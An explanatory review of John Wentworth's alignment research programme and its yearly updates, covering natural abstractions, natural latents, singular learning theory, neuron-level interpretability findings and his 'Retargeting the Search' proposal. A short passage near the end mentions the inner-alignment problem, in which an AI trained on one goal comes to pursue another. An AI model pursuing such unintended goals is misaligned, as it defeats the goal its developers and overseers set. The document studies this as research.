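# John Wentworth's "The Plan – 2022 Update": Progress, Surprises and Revised Timelines

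## The 2021 plan and the verdict a year later

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems whose goals match what people want. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, because people might not get a chance to correct a mistake in such a system's goals. John Wentworth is an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory. In December 2021 he set out his research program in *The Plan*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. He graded his progress in *The Plan − 2022 Update* on 1 December 2022. In both posts, he answers skeptical questions that he poses himself.

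In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (November 2021), Wentworth described himself as a 29-year-old independent researcher who applied for his own grants and set his own agenda. He had come to the subject through puzzles in biology and finance, as he told Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022. Biologists talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as if it gathered information, modeled its surroundings and made decisions, but their equations for it contain only changing chemical quantities, and they have no method for deriving goals from those equations. In finance, standard theorems imply that a trader whom nobody can exploit must act as if maximizing a single numerical score, called a utility function. An ideal market is just as hard to exploit but has no such function, because the prices it will accept depend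 on which of its traders have grown rich.

Both puzzles belong to agent foundations, the theory of what agents, goals and world models are in any system from bacteria to neural networks. The Plan's first step is to sort out the basic confusions in that theory. The second is ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that learns human values correctly and optimizes for them. (Steps three and four are a joke about profit.) All this has to happen before AGI kills everyone, and Wentworth thought the chance of success was better than even. He aimed at human values because success there would bring the best available outcome. He knew of only one strategy that might be easier and didn't have a flaw that was probably fatal, which was to simulate people working on alignment for a very long time. But he doubted that machine learning would imitate people accurately enough in time.

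### Theory before engineering

Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that iteration only helps people who can recognize an improvement. This is his reply to the objection that engineers usually make progress by building things and improving them. A glider designer can measure flight range and extend it every year without getting closer to the Moon. Alignment researchers can likewise invent measures of good behavior and raise the scores, but he expects little of that progress to carry over to AGI. This claim is central to his case, and he supports it mostly by analogy. Someone who thinks today's measures track the right thing, even roughly, has much less reason to put theory first.

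He still sees a use for engineering, which is to provoke and test theory. His own engineering goal was a "thermometer" for concepts, a device that could find the concepts in any system and present them in a standard format. He also counts the theory-practice gap, the work of turning a theorem into a method that works on real systems, as part of the first step because, in his view, someone whose theory fails in practice is still confused.

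Wentworth uses "fundamentally confused" to mean that researchers don't know which questions matter most, which approximations hold, what they can safely ignore, or how to split the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but he expects those answers to fail on new kinds of system. People who launch satellites, by contrast, know their subproblems and can trust that the list will still be right for the next mission. Wentworth's examples of confusion sound basic: whether *E. coli* is an agent, what kind of mathematical object human values are, and how an observer could tell whether one agent is trying to help another.

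The same worry about new systems is why he favors proofs. Suppose someone trains many neural networks, scores each for modularity (how far it divides into semi-separate parts), and fits a curve to the scores. The curve will predict well until an engineer builds a system unlike those in the sample. A proof that modularity arises under certain conditions is more useful then, because anyone can check whether the new system meets them.

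### Abstraction, and why it comes first

Wentworth usually uses "abstraction" to mean summarizing the information in a chunk of the world that is relevant far away. In the AXRP interview, he illustrated this with his water bottle. It contains roughly 10^23 particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Someone across the room needs little else to predict what the bottle will do, and can ignore the motion of its individual molecules.

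The natural abstraction hypothesis builds on this. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) Wentworth splits it into three claims:

- Most physical systems have summaries of this kind, far smaller than the systems themselves.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many different kinds of mind, trained or evolved in the same world, learn approximately the same ones.

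He considers the hypothesis an empirical question and wrote in 2021 that the tools to test it did not yet exist. If it is true, an AI trained on our world should contain something close to our concept of a tree or a person, and researchers could hope to find that concept and refer to it precisely.

One of his arguments for it is about how babies learn words. There are 2^n possible images of *n* bits, so there are 2^(2^n) ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A learner with no prior expectations would need about 2^n labeled examples to settle on one of these ways, and Wentworth put *n* at about a million. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must start with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can refer to. This seems right, but babies also share an evolved brain, so the argument supports built-in human expectations better than it supports the third claim, that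 a neural network will end up with the same concepts.

Wentworth puts abstraction ahead of everything else because people run into it from many directions, usually several steps into some other problem. Defining an agent requires drawing a line between the agent and its environment, but there is no such line in physics. Writing down human values requires referring to things like trees and people, because people care little about individual quantum fluctuations. Researchers meet the same obstacle when they try to limit an AI's side effects, or when they work on interpretability, which means working out what the internal parts of a neural network represent and compute.

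Wentworth turned this into a general rule in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (October 2022). A high-schooler who wants to be a doctor can follow a plan because the steps are known. But someone in 1940 who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier didn't know the steps, and could be confident only that there would be surprises. He advises that person to sketch several plans, treat each as a prediction of how things might go, and work on the "robust bottlenecks", the subproblems that block many of the plans. In 1940 that might have meant quick prototyping and better ways to see electric fields inside a material.

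The rule was tested within the year. Wentworth came to think that corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction, might be a better first goal than human values, but his daily work hardly changed because he needed to understand abstraction for either goal. As further evidence, he points to two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, who had arrived at roughly the same problem by different routes. Outsiders could check only part of this evidence. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth answered that Garrabrant had not published much on the topic yet. The rule also has a drawback that Wentworth doesn't discuss. If the research agenda survives every change of plan, outsiders can learn little from a plan's failure about whether the agenda is any good.

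### What MIRI got wrong, and the roadmap

Progress in agent foundations had been slow by 2021, so Wentworth had to explain why he expected to go faster. Most of the earlier work had been done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *The Plan*, he argues that MIRI had asked slightly wrong questions in slightly wrong ways. Its researchers mainly wanted to know how to design an AGI with certain guarantees, such as values that stay stable when the system rewrites itself. They were less focused on understanding agents in general. He cites their work on decision theories built out of formal proofs, which would be an unnatural way to study how a bacterium makes decisions.

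His other example is MIRI's work on "tiling agents", agents that make copies of themselves. Wentworth sees this as a baseline model of evolution, to which a theorist could add small copying errors and compare the results with real organisms. MIRI instead framed the problem as one proof system proving things about its successor, which suits a self-modifying AI and little else. He expects a more general theory to be more useful and easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning all provide data on it. He adds that the criticism fits some people at MIRI much better than others, that the group had been moving toward his view, and that it was still the best organization at this sort of work.

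MIRI's side has a reasonable argument, which Filan put to Wentworth in the AXRP interview. A very powerful AI may resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles *E. coli*, which would be a reason to study the ideal directly. Wentworth agreed that the ideal matters, as the limit that real agents approach. But theorists need some basis for their picture of the ideal, and studying real agents can expose mistakes in it, as studying markets had done with the theorems about utility.

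After abstraction, the roadmap turns to selection theorems. Wentworth defined these in *Selection Theorems* (September 2021) as results about what kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, neural network training or competition for profit, tends to produce in a broad class of environments. A full answer would cover what an agent's parts are (a goal, a world model), what passes between them, and how they sit in the underlying physical system. The theorems about unexploitable traders are an early example, though real agents don't quite meet their assumptions. As a starting point for new theorems, he suggests asking whether a general theorem explains why animals that never move don't usually develop brains.

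Wentworth expected most of the remaining progress to come from this line of work, beginning with modularity. Among good solutions, evolution and training favor those that many nearby variants share and that survive small changes in the environment. Informal arguments suggest that this pushes systems towards modular structure, but nobody had made those arguments precise, and Wentworth told Filan that the field did not yet have the right language for modularity.

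### The first year

In December 2022, Wentworth judged that The Plan was going "pretty well". Progress had kept pace with his private estimate of eight years, or was perhaps slightly ahead of it. He had expected things to go worse than his gut told him, so this made him a little more optimistic. His theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected, but putting it into practice had gone slightly slower, and the efficient algorithms he had hoped for by mid-2022 did not appear. He noted that this pattern can be a sign of theory losing touch with reality, but thought the gap was still too small to worry about. He acknowledges that these judgments are gut feelings about his own work.

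He had also spent less time than planned on both theoretical and practical research. In the first half of 2022 he said yes to nearly every conference and workshop, which he now called a mistake. He also spent time writing introductory posts about alignment strategies because no good standard sources existed. He had already told a reader that many of these posts were of "frankly mediocre quality" by his usual standards.

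The rest went into training people, mostly in MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. Wentworth describes his methods in *MATS Models* (2022). He put participants into teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third member who drew out the others' ideas and wrote them up. In one exercise, the Alignment Game Tree, about 15 people listed strategies for alignment, then ways each would fail, then patches, then ways the patches would fail. Wentworth wanted them to see early which problems keep coming back.

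In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that his version of the program saves participants at least three years in getting past "the same first few bad ideas" and on to potentially useful work. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from about a dozen trainees that summer, whom he described in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (September 2022). Their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along, a "very tentative and subjective impression". His baseline, that newcomers usually need about five years, rested on "very limited data". He had no comparison group, and he admitted in *MATS Models* that he did not know whether the workshops install the skills in a lasting way. The December update raised his estimate from "about three years" to "at least three" without giving new evidence.

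The estimate also depends on Wentworth being right about which ideas are bad. His leading example is training an AI to help align AI, which he guessed was the first idea of about 75% of newcomers from machine learning. Some readers objected that the ideas he considered bad were reasonable research directions. Another reader warned that a fast track could make errors in the conventional wisdom harder to find, because trainees would hear a plausible explanation before they noticed the problem. Wentworth replied to a similar worry that he gave trainees little feedback on their ideas so that they would not get used to deferring to him.

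A trainee from the next round described the program in more detail in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (December 2022). The workshops ran four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. The trainee thought the program was very good and especially liked turning an intuitive idea into a formal definition, but made almost no progress on the neural-network experiments. Wentworth replied, agreeing that many exercises had needed more time. The account suggests that the training was worthwhile, but it contains no evidence about the three-year figure.

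Readers liked the review, which had 240 points on LessWrong at a later count. The site's editors curated it, meaning they recommended it to all readers. The editor who explained the choice liked having a clear sense of what Wentworth had been doing and why, and found the optimism not entirely foolhardy. This editor cared most about the suggestion that alignment might be acquiring a paradigm, a shared set of questions and methods, which the editor had not expected. The editor also said they were not an alignment researcher and put limited weight on the assessment. A later reviewer praised the practice of a full-time researcher reporting every year on an approach they are hopeful about.

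The most substantial doubt in the comments was whether natural abstractions would help even if they exist. One reader argued that an AI may well learn what a tree is, but that its safety could depend on edge cases, such as whether a palm counts as one. Wentworth replied that a concept is more like a cluster of similar things than a line drawn around them, and that the natural abstraction is the summary of the cluster, such as its center and spread. The reader was still uneasy, because slightly different training data would shift the cluster a little and so change the classification of many borderline cases, where the reader expected most of the danger to be.

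## The theory of abstraction and the attempts to apply it

At the time of the 2022 review, Wentworth's main result about which information stays relevant far away was the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. He published it in 2021 in *The Telephone Theorem*.

### What survives at a distance

Let M₀ be the original message in a chain and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each of which depends only on the one before it. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ measures, in bits, how much one reveals about the other. It can't rise from one step to the next or fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost no information about M₀. In the long run, the chain either passes a piece of information on almost perfectly or loses it altogether.

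Wentworth also worked out that transmission is perfect only if some function of each message always equals a function of the next, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), and its value carries all the information Mₙ contains about M₀. In the whispering game, the length of the message might be such a function, even when the players garble the words.

In physics, the "messages" can be layers of matter or successive moments. For a sealed box of gas, Mₙ is the exact state of all the molecules at moment n. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who starts with a tiny error soon knows nothing useful about single molecules. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed, and soon only they help with prediction. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth stresses that this is a fact about the gas and would be equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

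Sometimes a quantity stabilizes only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two new strings to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats this with every new string, making a small random error each time. The average length changes less with each generation, because the errors cancel out over more strings. It therefore stays close to the original length, even though individual strings drift away from it.

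One reader of the post found the mathematics close to tautological. On this reading, the theorem amounts to saying that it is enough to keep the probabilities Mₙ implies for M₀ in order to predict M₀, and that information loss cannot continue forever. That seems a fair description of the proof. The theorem gives no general way to find the conserved quantities, and physicists already knew them in the case of the gas. The reader also pointed out that the proof assumes the loss eventually stops completely, while in a real system it may only slow down.

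### The maximum-entropy form

An algorithm for finding abstractions needs to know what they look like mathematically. In *Maxent and Abstractions: Current Best Arguments* (May 2022), Wentworth proposed an answer for Bayes nets, which are networks of variables in which each depends directly on only a few "parents". Write x for the detailed state of the system and h for its high-level summary. The proposal is that

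P[x | h] = (1/Z) · P[x] · exp( λ(h) · Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ) )

Each fᵢ is a feature of one variable and its parents, λ(h) is a set of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The summary affects the details only by setting the weights on a sum of local features. Physicists use the same form for a gas, where fᵢ is the energy of molecule *i* and the weight depends on the temperature. A distribution of this form is called "maximum-entropy" because it leaves as much uncertainty as possible given the average values of those sums.

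The proposal was attractive because it would make abstractions much easier to compute and use. A summary could in principle be any function of an enormous number of variables, but if the proposal is right, a program only has to find the local features and add them up.

In May, Wentworth had two partial arguments. The first starts from the Telephone Theorem. Each step along the chain mixes probability distributions together, and mixing doesn't reduce entropy, so everything except the conserved quantities should end up as uncertain as possible. He called this hand-wavy, but it held up when he tested it on small systems. It also treats information as moving along a single line, so it can't explain why the features should be local. The second argument involves repeatedly redrawing the variables, one at a time, each according to its neighbors. Only information stored in many places survives this,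 and a theorem from statistics then gives almost the right formula, with some awkward exceptions. Wentworth didn't know whether the two arguments would still give the same abstractions in realistic, approximate cases.

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth said he had finally found a satisfying proof for Bayes nets. He planned to publish it in a paper, then implement the algorithms it implied. The result does not seem to have held up. By May 2023 he no longer believed in the form he had hoped for a year earlier, and *Natural Latents: The Math*, from the end of that year, lists a maximum-entropy form only as a conjecture. The obvious proof requires every combination of values to have a probability above zero, but exact natural abstractions need some combinations to be impossible. For example, one half of a gas at equilibrium cannot be hot while the other half is cold.

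### The experiments of 2022

Wentworth had hoped for efficient algorithms, but he had a couple of experiments to report instead. He and Jeffery Andrade each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, and the attempts "basically did not work". The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbors. It looks like a good test because the rule is fully known and people easily pick out the shapes that move across the grid.

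He had more luck with a neural network that generates images, where his attempt to calculate abstractions that were "local", in a sense he did not spell out, worked "quite well". He did not write up either experiment. Two years later, in the comments on *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he explained that the network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. His goal had also been modest, as he was hoping to "move any stuff in any natural way at all". The small network and modest goal make the result much weaker evidence than the review suggests.

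At the end of 2024, a reader reminded Wentworth of his warning that theory running ahead of practice can be a red flag. He replied that applying the theory had been about as difficult as he expected. He worried more about the opposite mistake, that people would study current networks closely and find the results had little relevance to future ones.

### Natural latents

Wentworth later said that the biggest problem with the mathematics in 2022 was that it handled approximation badly. The Telephone Theorem describes an infinite limit, but real systems are finite and noisy. During 2023, he and his collaborator David Lorell developed a replacement, the natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity that helps explain observations but is not directly observed.

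Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. To someone who knows Λ, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either part is enough on its own to work out Λ.

Mediation ensures that the summary includes everything the two parts share, and redundancy ensures that it excludes anything found in only one of them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. Two well-separated chunks have the same temperature, and given that temperature, their molecules move independently.

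Each condition has an error term, measured in bits:

- ε_med ≥ D_KL( P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ] )
- ε_red ≥ H(Λ | Xᵢ), for each *i*

The first uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it equals the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The second is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. Both are finite numbers, so a theorist can track them through a proof and see how much they weaken the conclusion.

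The main result is about translating between two agents' latents. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so everything they share must pass through it. Alice can read her latent off either variable, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must determine it. In the approximate case, H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. Conversely, if Alice's latent is guaranteed to be determined by any mediating latent Bob chooses, the guarantee must hold when he chooses X₁ itself, which trivially satisfies mediation. X₁ alone must therefore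 determine Alice's latent. The same holds for X₂, and these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

This result is stronger than the Telephone Theorem, but it guarantees only that a translation exists. Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their concepts correspond. They must also agree beforehand on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂.

### A coin flipped in two batches

Suppose a coin with an unknown probability of heads, p, is flipped in two batches of 500. For someone who knows p, the first batch gives no further information about the second, so mediation holds exactly. Each batch alone also gives a good estimate of p. The standard deviation of the share of heads is √(p(1−p)/500), which is about 0.02 for a fair coin, so the two estimates usually agree to within a few hundredths. That makes p an approximate natural latent. Two single flips have no good natural latent,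 because one flip gives so little information about p.

The exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips fails as a summary, even though it looks equally good. Anyone who knows the total and the first batch can find the number of heads in the second by subtraction, so the batches are no longer independent. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes this point with a die, and Wentworth warns there that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from such small differences.

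Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a cruder quantity, the side that comes up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. They assume that every value of p is equally likely beforehand. After seeing a second batch, an observer would still have an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. Mediation is exact here, so by the theorem p determines the result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

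The coin also shows a weakness in the stricter definition. No finite batch can determine every digit of p, so the redundancy condition can only apply to a rounded value, and rounding leaves the batches slightly dependent. The 2023 version had a looser condition, which only required the two parts to give about the same information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. A later note on the forum version of *Natural Latents* withdraws this claim because the proof had a fatal flaw, and the problem is still open. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the claim, but it is now less clear how often real systems meet the theorem's conditions.

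### Two attempts at a product

By late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell thought the mathematics was ready to use, and they tried to build a tool whose users would tell them how well it worked. They chose an image editor that would let people adjust natural latents inside a standard image-generating network to make edits such as moving one person's head. They hoped these latents would match human concepts better than the variables in earlier tools did.

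They called the approach a "speedrun" because they took the easiest and hackiest option at every turn. They expected to learn something even if it failed, but after three or four months it did not work very well and they had learned little. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth calls the project "a pretty major mistake". He estimates that the results were about as good as those from the MNIST network, measured against a much higher bar. That suggests little practical progress in two years, although a rushed test is weak evidence against the theory.

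They then spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. To simulate a fluid at several scales at once, someone usually has to decide which summary statistics matter at each scale and program each level by hand. An engine based on natural latents would ideally find those summaries automatically, and Wentworth thought it could make existing simulators obsolete. By the end of 2024, the project had produced nothing notable.

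### What natural latents still do not supply

*The Plan − 2025 Update* calls natural latents a major foothold and says one could argue that they are the only rigorous one so far. Wentworth and Lorell had moved on to looking for the next, and they list four gaps:

- Diagrams. Technical descriptions, from circuits to dependency graphs, nearly always take the form of boxes joined by lines. They would like to prove that this format works for any high-level description, or find out what does.
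- Representation. Natural latents specify what information a summary has to carry, but say little about how to write it down.
- Laws. The theory may identify which variables belong in a gas law or a circuit law without giving the relationship between them.
- Filling in detail. Given the high-level summary, there is still no efficient way to generate a realistic small patch of the low-level system.

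Wentworth is candid about the gaps, which are large. A person who knows that voltage and current are the right variables still can't predict a circuit's behavior without Ohm's law. One reader also questioned whether the first item on the list is a fact about the world. The reader argued that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once, so they draw diagrams only where a simple one will do. For example, nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because it would have too many arrows to read.

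### Critics and replies

Two assessments appeared in March 2023, before the work on natural latents. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had studied Wentworth's work the year before, credited him with fine intuitions and with trying to solve the whole problem, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) was more detailed. It gave formal proofs of several results, including the Telephone Theorem, and criticized the agenda's progress, its relevance to alignment and its research methods.

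They also distinguished the natural abstraction hypothesis, that many different minds learn similar abstractions, from the claim that redundant information is the correct mathematical description of those abstractions. The hypothesis could be true even if the second claim is false, so evidence that people and neural networks share concepts does little to support Wentworth's mathematics. Natural latents address the complaint about infinite limits, but they don't show whether redundant information is the right description.

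Another criticism is that abstractions depend on the observer, since which summary is useful seems to depend on what an observer can sense and what it is trying to predict. *Abstractions are not Natural* raises this criticism, as did an earlier post from a slightly different angle. Wentworth's best reply uses the example of a gas. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he quotes Soares's own observation that an omniscient being could follow a single molecule, but that humans and superintelligences alike must use the same statistical distribution.

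This reply works only when the observers are predicting the same thing. The translation theorem has the same limit, because Alice and Bob must already agree about X₁ and X₂, and a creature with very different senses might not. A reviewer of the natural latents work pointed out that a mind with much more computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalog of types of tree. The information would still be there, as the theorem requires, but it could be hard for anyone else to find. Another reader argued that concepts such as love and humor may depend on how human minds are built, which the gas example doesn't address.

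Other readers doubted that the theory covers enough. One thought that Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and treating particular objects, such as one rigid body, like categories, such as trees. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. These critics have a good case so far, because the theory's clearest successes are with gases, coins and dice, where people already knew the right summary.

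### From grokking to singular learning theory

Natural latents describe patterns in the world, but Wentworth also needs to know how training puts those patterns into a neural network. In December 2022, his working hypothesis about this was that "grokking" is literally a phase change, like water freezing. A network groks when it first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. On this hypothesis, the network is coupled to its environment by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to reduce its errors. Wentworth added that he might drop the idea within weeks.

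A year later his interest had moved to singular learning theory, which also involves phase changes. It studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same behavior, as happens in neural networks. The older Bayesian information criterion penalizes a model with *d* parameters by (d/2) log n after *n* observations. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a "learning coefficient", which roughly measures how many parameters affect the model's behavior. As the data grow, the balance between accuracy and this penalty can shift, abruptly changing which solution is favored.

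In *The Plan − 2023 Version* Wentworth guessed that the theory had "the right conceptual picture". He was less sure of its measures, because the older formula had never been a very good approximation and he had not tried the new coefficient much himself. By 2025 he thought something like the theory was probably a necessary tool, but that it did not explain how a network represents the structure of its environment.

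One reader replied that even this was probably wrong. The basic theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, which in effect tests every possible setting of the network against all the data, whereas real training only explores nearby settings. If a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all are in place, a local method would need something like e^(1000c) steps to find it, where *c* is a constant, so in practice it never would. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the number of steps drops to about e^(50c). The reader had not fully worked this out or tested it, and agreed that the Bayesian picture was a good place to start. If the objection is right, what a network learns depends on the route training takes, and a theory of natural abstraction has to explain why different routes would lead to the same concepts.

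## Reading a network's concepts and choosing a goal for it

Wentworth wants a theory of abstraction so that people can find an AI's concepts and use them to set its goal. In the 2022 review, he says that interpretability is mainly about matching structures inside a network to structures in its environment, and that many researchers had not yet absorbed this. Interpreting a pattern in a network therefore also requires a good account of the structures in the environment. He calls a plain-language label with no mathematical structure behind it "approximately-useless", and considers a formula that doesn't follow real divisions in the world little better.

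He explains the objection to labels in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. A translation from a network's concepts into English helps only if the network's concept matches what a person understands by the words, even in unfamiliar situations, and nobody has a reliable way to check that. He would prefer a translation into math, which for him includes computer code, because he thinks math is one of the few things engineers can build on robustly.

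### Who picks the unit

Interpretability researchers also have to decide which parts of the network to translate. Some study single neurons, and others study directions in the space of the network's activity or simple components of its weight matrices. These units are often "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers pick units that are easy to measure, though many people take it as a sign that networks are irreducibly messy. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". For example, someone who insists on describing a network as a decision tree will need an enormous tree, and may wrongly conclude that no human could understand the network.

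He doesn't ask for perfect units. Suppose U is what someone wants, V is a measurable stand-in, and the two never differ by more than ε. If x is the best option according to V and y is the best according to U, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

so optimizing the stand-in costs at most 2ε. The trouble starts when the stand-in fails completely somewhere, as in the story of the Soviet nail factory that was judged on the number of nails and made useless thumbtacks. Wentworth argues that some definitions hold up everywhere. An engineer who removes all correlation between a device's secrets and its radio signal can still leak information through subtler statistics, but one who removes all mutual information can't.

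A weakness of the argument is that messy results can't refute it if every messy result counts as proof of a badly chosen unit. Wentworth relies on precedents instead. He once believed evolved organisms were too complicated to understand, but changed his mind when he read about the regular, readable circuits through which genes control one another.

### Pixels or words

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth also calls the field's focus on language models a mistake. He cares about physical things, and images have a simpler relationship to them than text does. A link between "human" and "dog" inside a language model is a link between words, and working out what it implies about people and dogs is itself a hard problem. An image model has to build dogs out of pixels, so a researcher studying one also learns which lower-level patterns make up a dog.

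One commenter argued that the laws of how networks learn, such as when they become modular, are probably much the same whatever the training data. But another pointed out that an image is a messy grid of colors showing a scene from one angle, while text arrives already divided into useful concepts. Wentworth answered that this preprocessing is one of the main things researchers need to understand. Text is a reasonable place to study how networks learn in general, but it leaves out the step from raw sensation to concepts, which is what his theory is about.

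### The return of the neuron

The strongest new evidence on which unit to use is about the neuron, which most of the field had given up on. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons were as sparse a set of features as autoencoder features.

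*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata, goes further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. The essay revisits InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job.

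On this account, much of the apparent mixing arises because what a neuron detects expands step by step. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict their activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

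In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, the neuron added two unrelated concepts. One neuron seems incoherent from its inputs alone, because it fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but its output is clear, since it adds the name "John" in both cases.

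These results count against part of Wentworth's diagnosis. He had named neurons as an example of a unit people pick for convenience, but much of their bad reputation now seems due to poor tools and awkward architectures. His broader expectation, that networks contain a lot of understandable structure, looks more plausible than it did in 2023. The researchers also settled the matter much as he recommends, by examining networks and testing whether a unit works.

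But the "John" neuron also illustrates his complaint about language models. A program and an evangelist have little in common except a name, so the neuron tracks a pattern in text rather than a kind of thing in the world. Goodfire's descriptions are still English sentences, although they have passed tests that a bare label would fail.

The neuron may not be the right unit for every part of a network either. Each neuron in a language model adds its result to the "residual stream", a shared record that later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in that stream but not in the neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, likewise expects researchers to need different tools for different parts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In one of the company's vision models, a small group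 of dimensions tracks a walking wolf, including its body parts and three-dimensional position. That is much closer to what Wentworth asked for, because the structure in the network corresponds to the structure of an animal.

Larger models may also be harder to read in practice. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep active to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token (the small chunk of text a model handles at each step) rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction in the largest model therefore means going through far more neurons, even if each is easy to understand.

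None of this shows whether different networks learn the same concepts, which Wentworth's hypothesis requires, because a network can be easy to read and still have concepts that other networks lack. Cammarata's image networks offer a hint, because they stayed readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for specific cars. That looks like one set of concepts at different levels of detail, but the networks were versions of a single design, so it is weak evidence about very different minds.

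### Retargeting the Search

Suppose researchers could read an AI's concepts well. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a 2022 post, Wentworth proposes using them directly to set the AI's goal. The plan rests on two assumptions, which *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* states at the outset. The AI must have an internal concept of some suitable target, such as human values or what its user intends. It must also have developed a general-purpose search process, a part that can take in almost any goal and look for a way to reach it. Researchers would then:

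1. Find the AI's concept of the target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process so that it works towards that concept.

This would remove the "inner alignment" problem, in which training rewards one goal but the AI comes to pursue another, because researchers would set the goal by hand. They would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth expects that they would need to write the target in the AI's own concepts, since a ready-made target may not exist, and to repeat the rewiring throughout training. He didn't think the basic version was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

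The second assumption drew the most criticism. One commenter argued that training favors efficient shortcuts over search, because an AI that can perform only 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. If it considers ten plans and picks the best, most of the work is coming up with those ten, so changing how it chooses among them may achieve little. For example, a chess engine's rules of thumb and endgame tables help it win, but they'd be useless if someone asked it to maximize the number of pawns it ever has.

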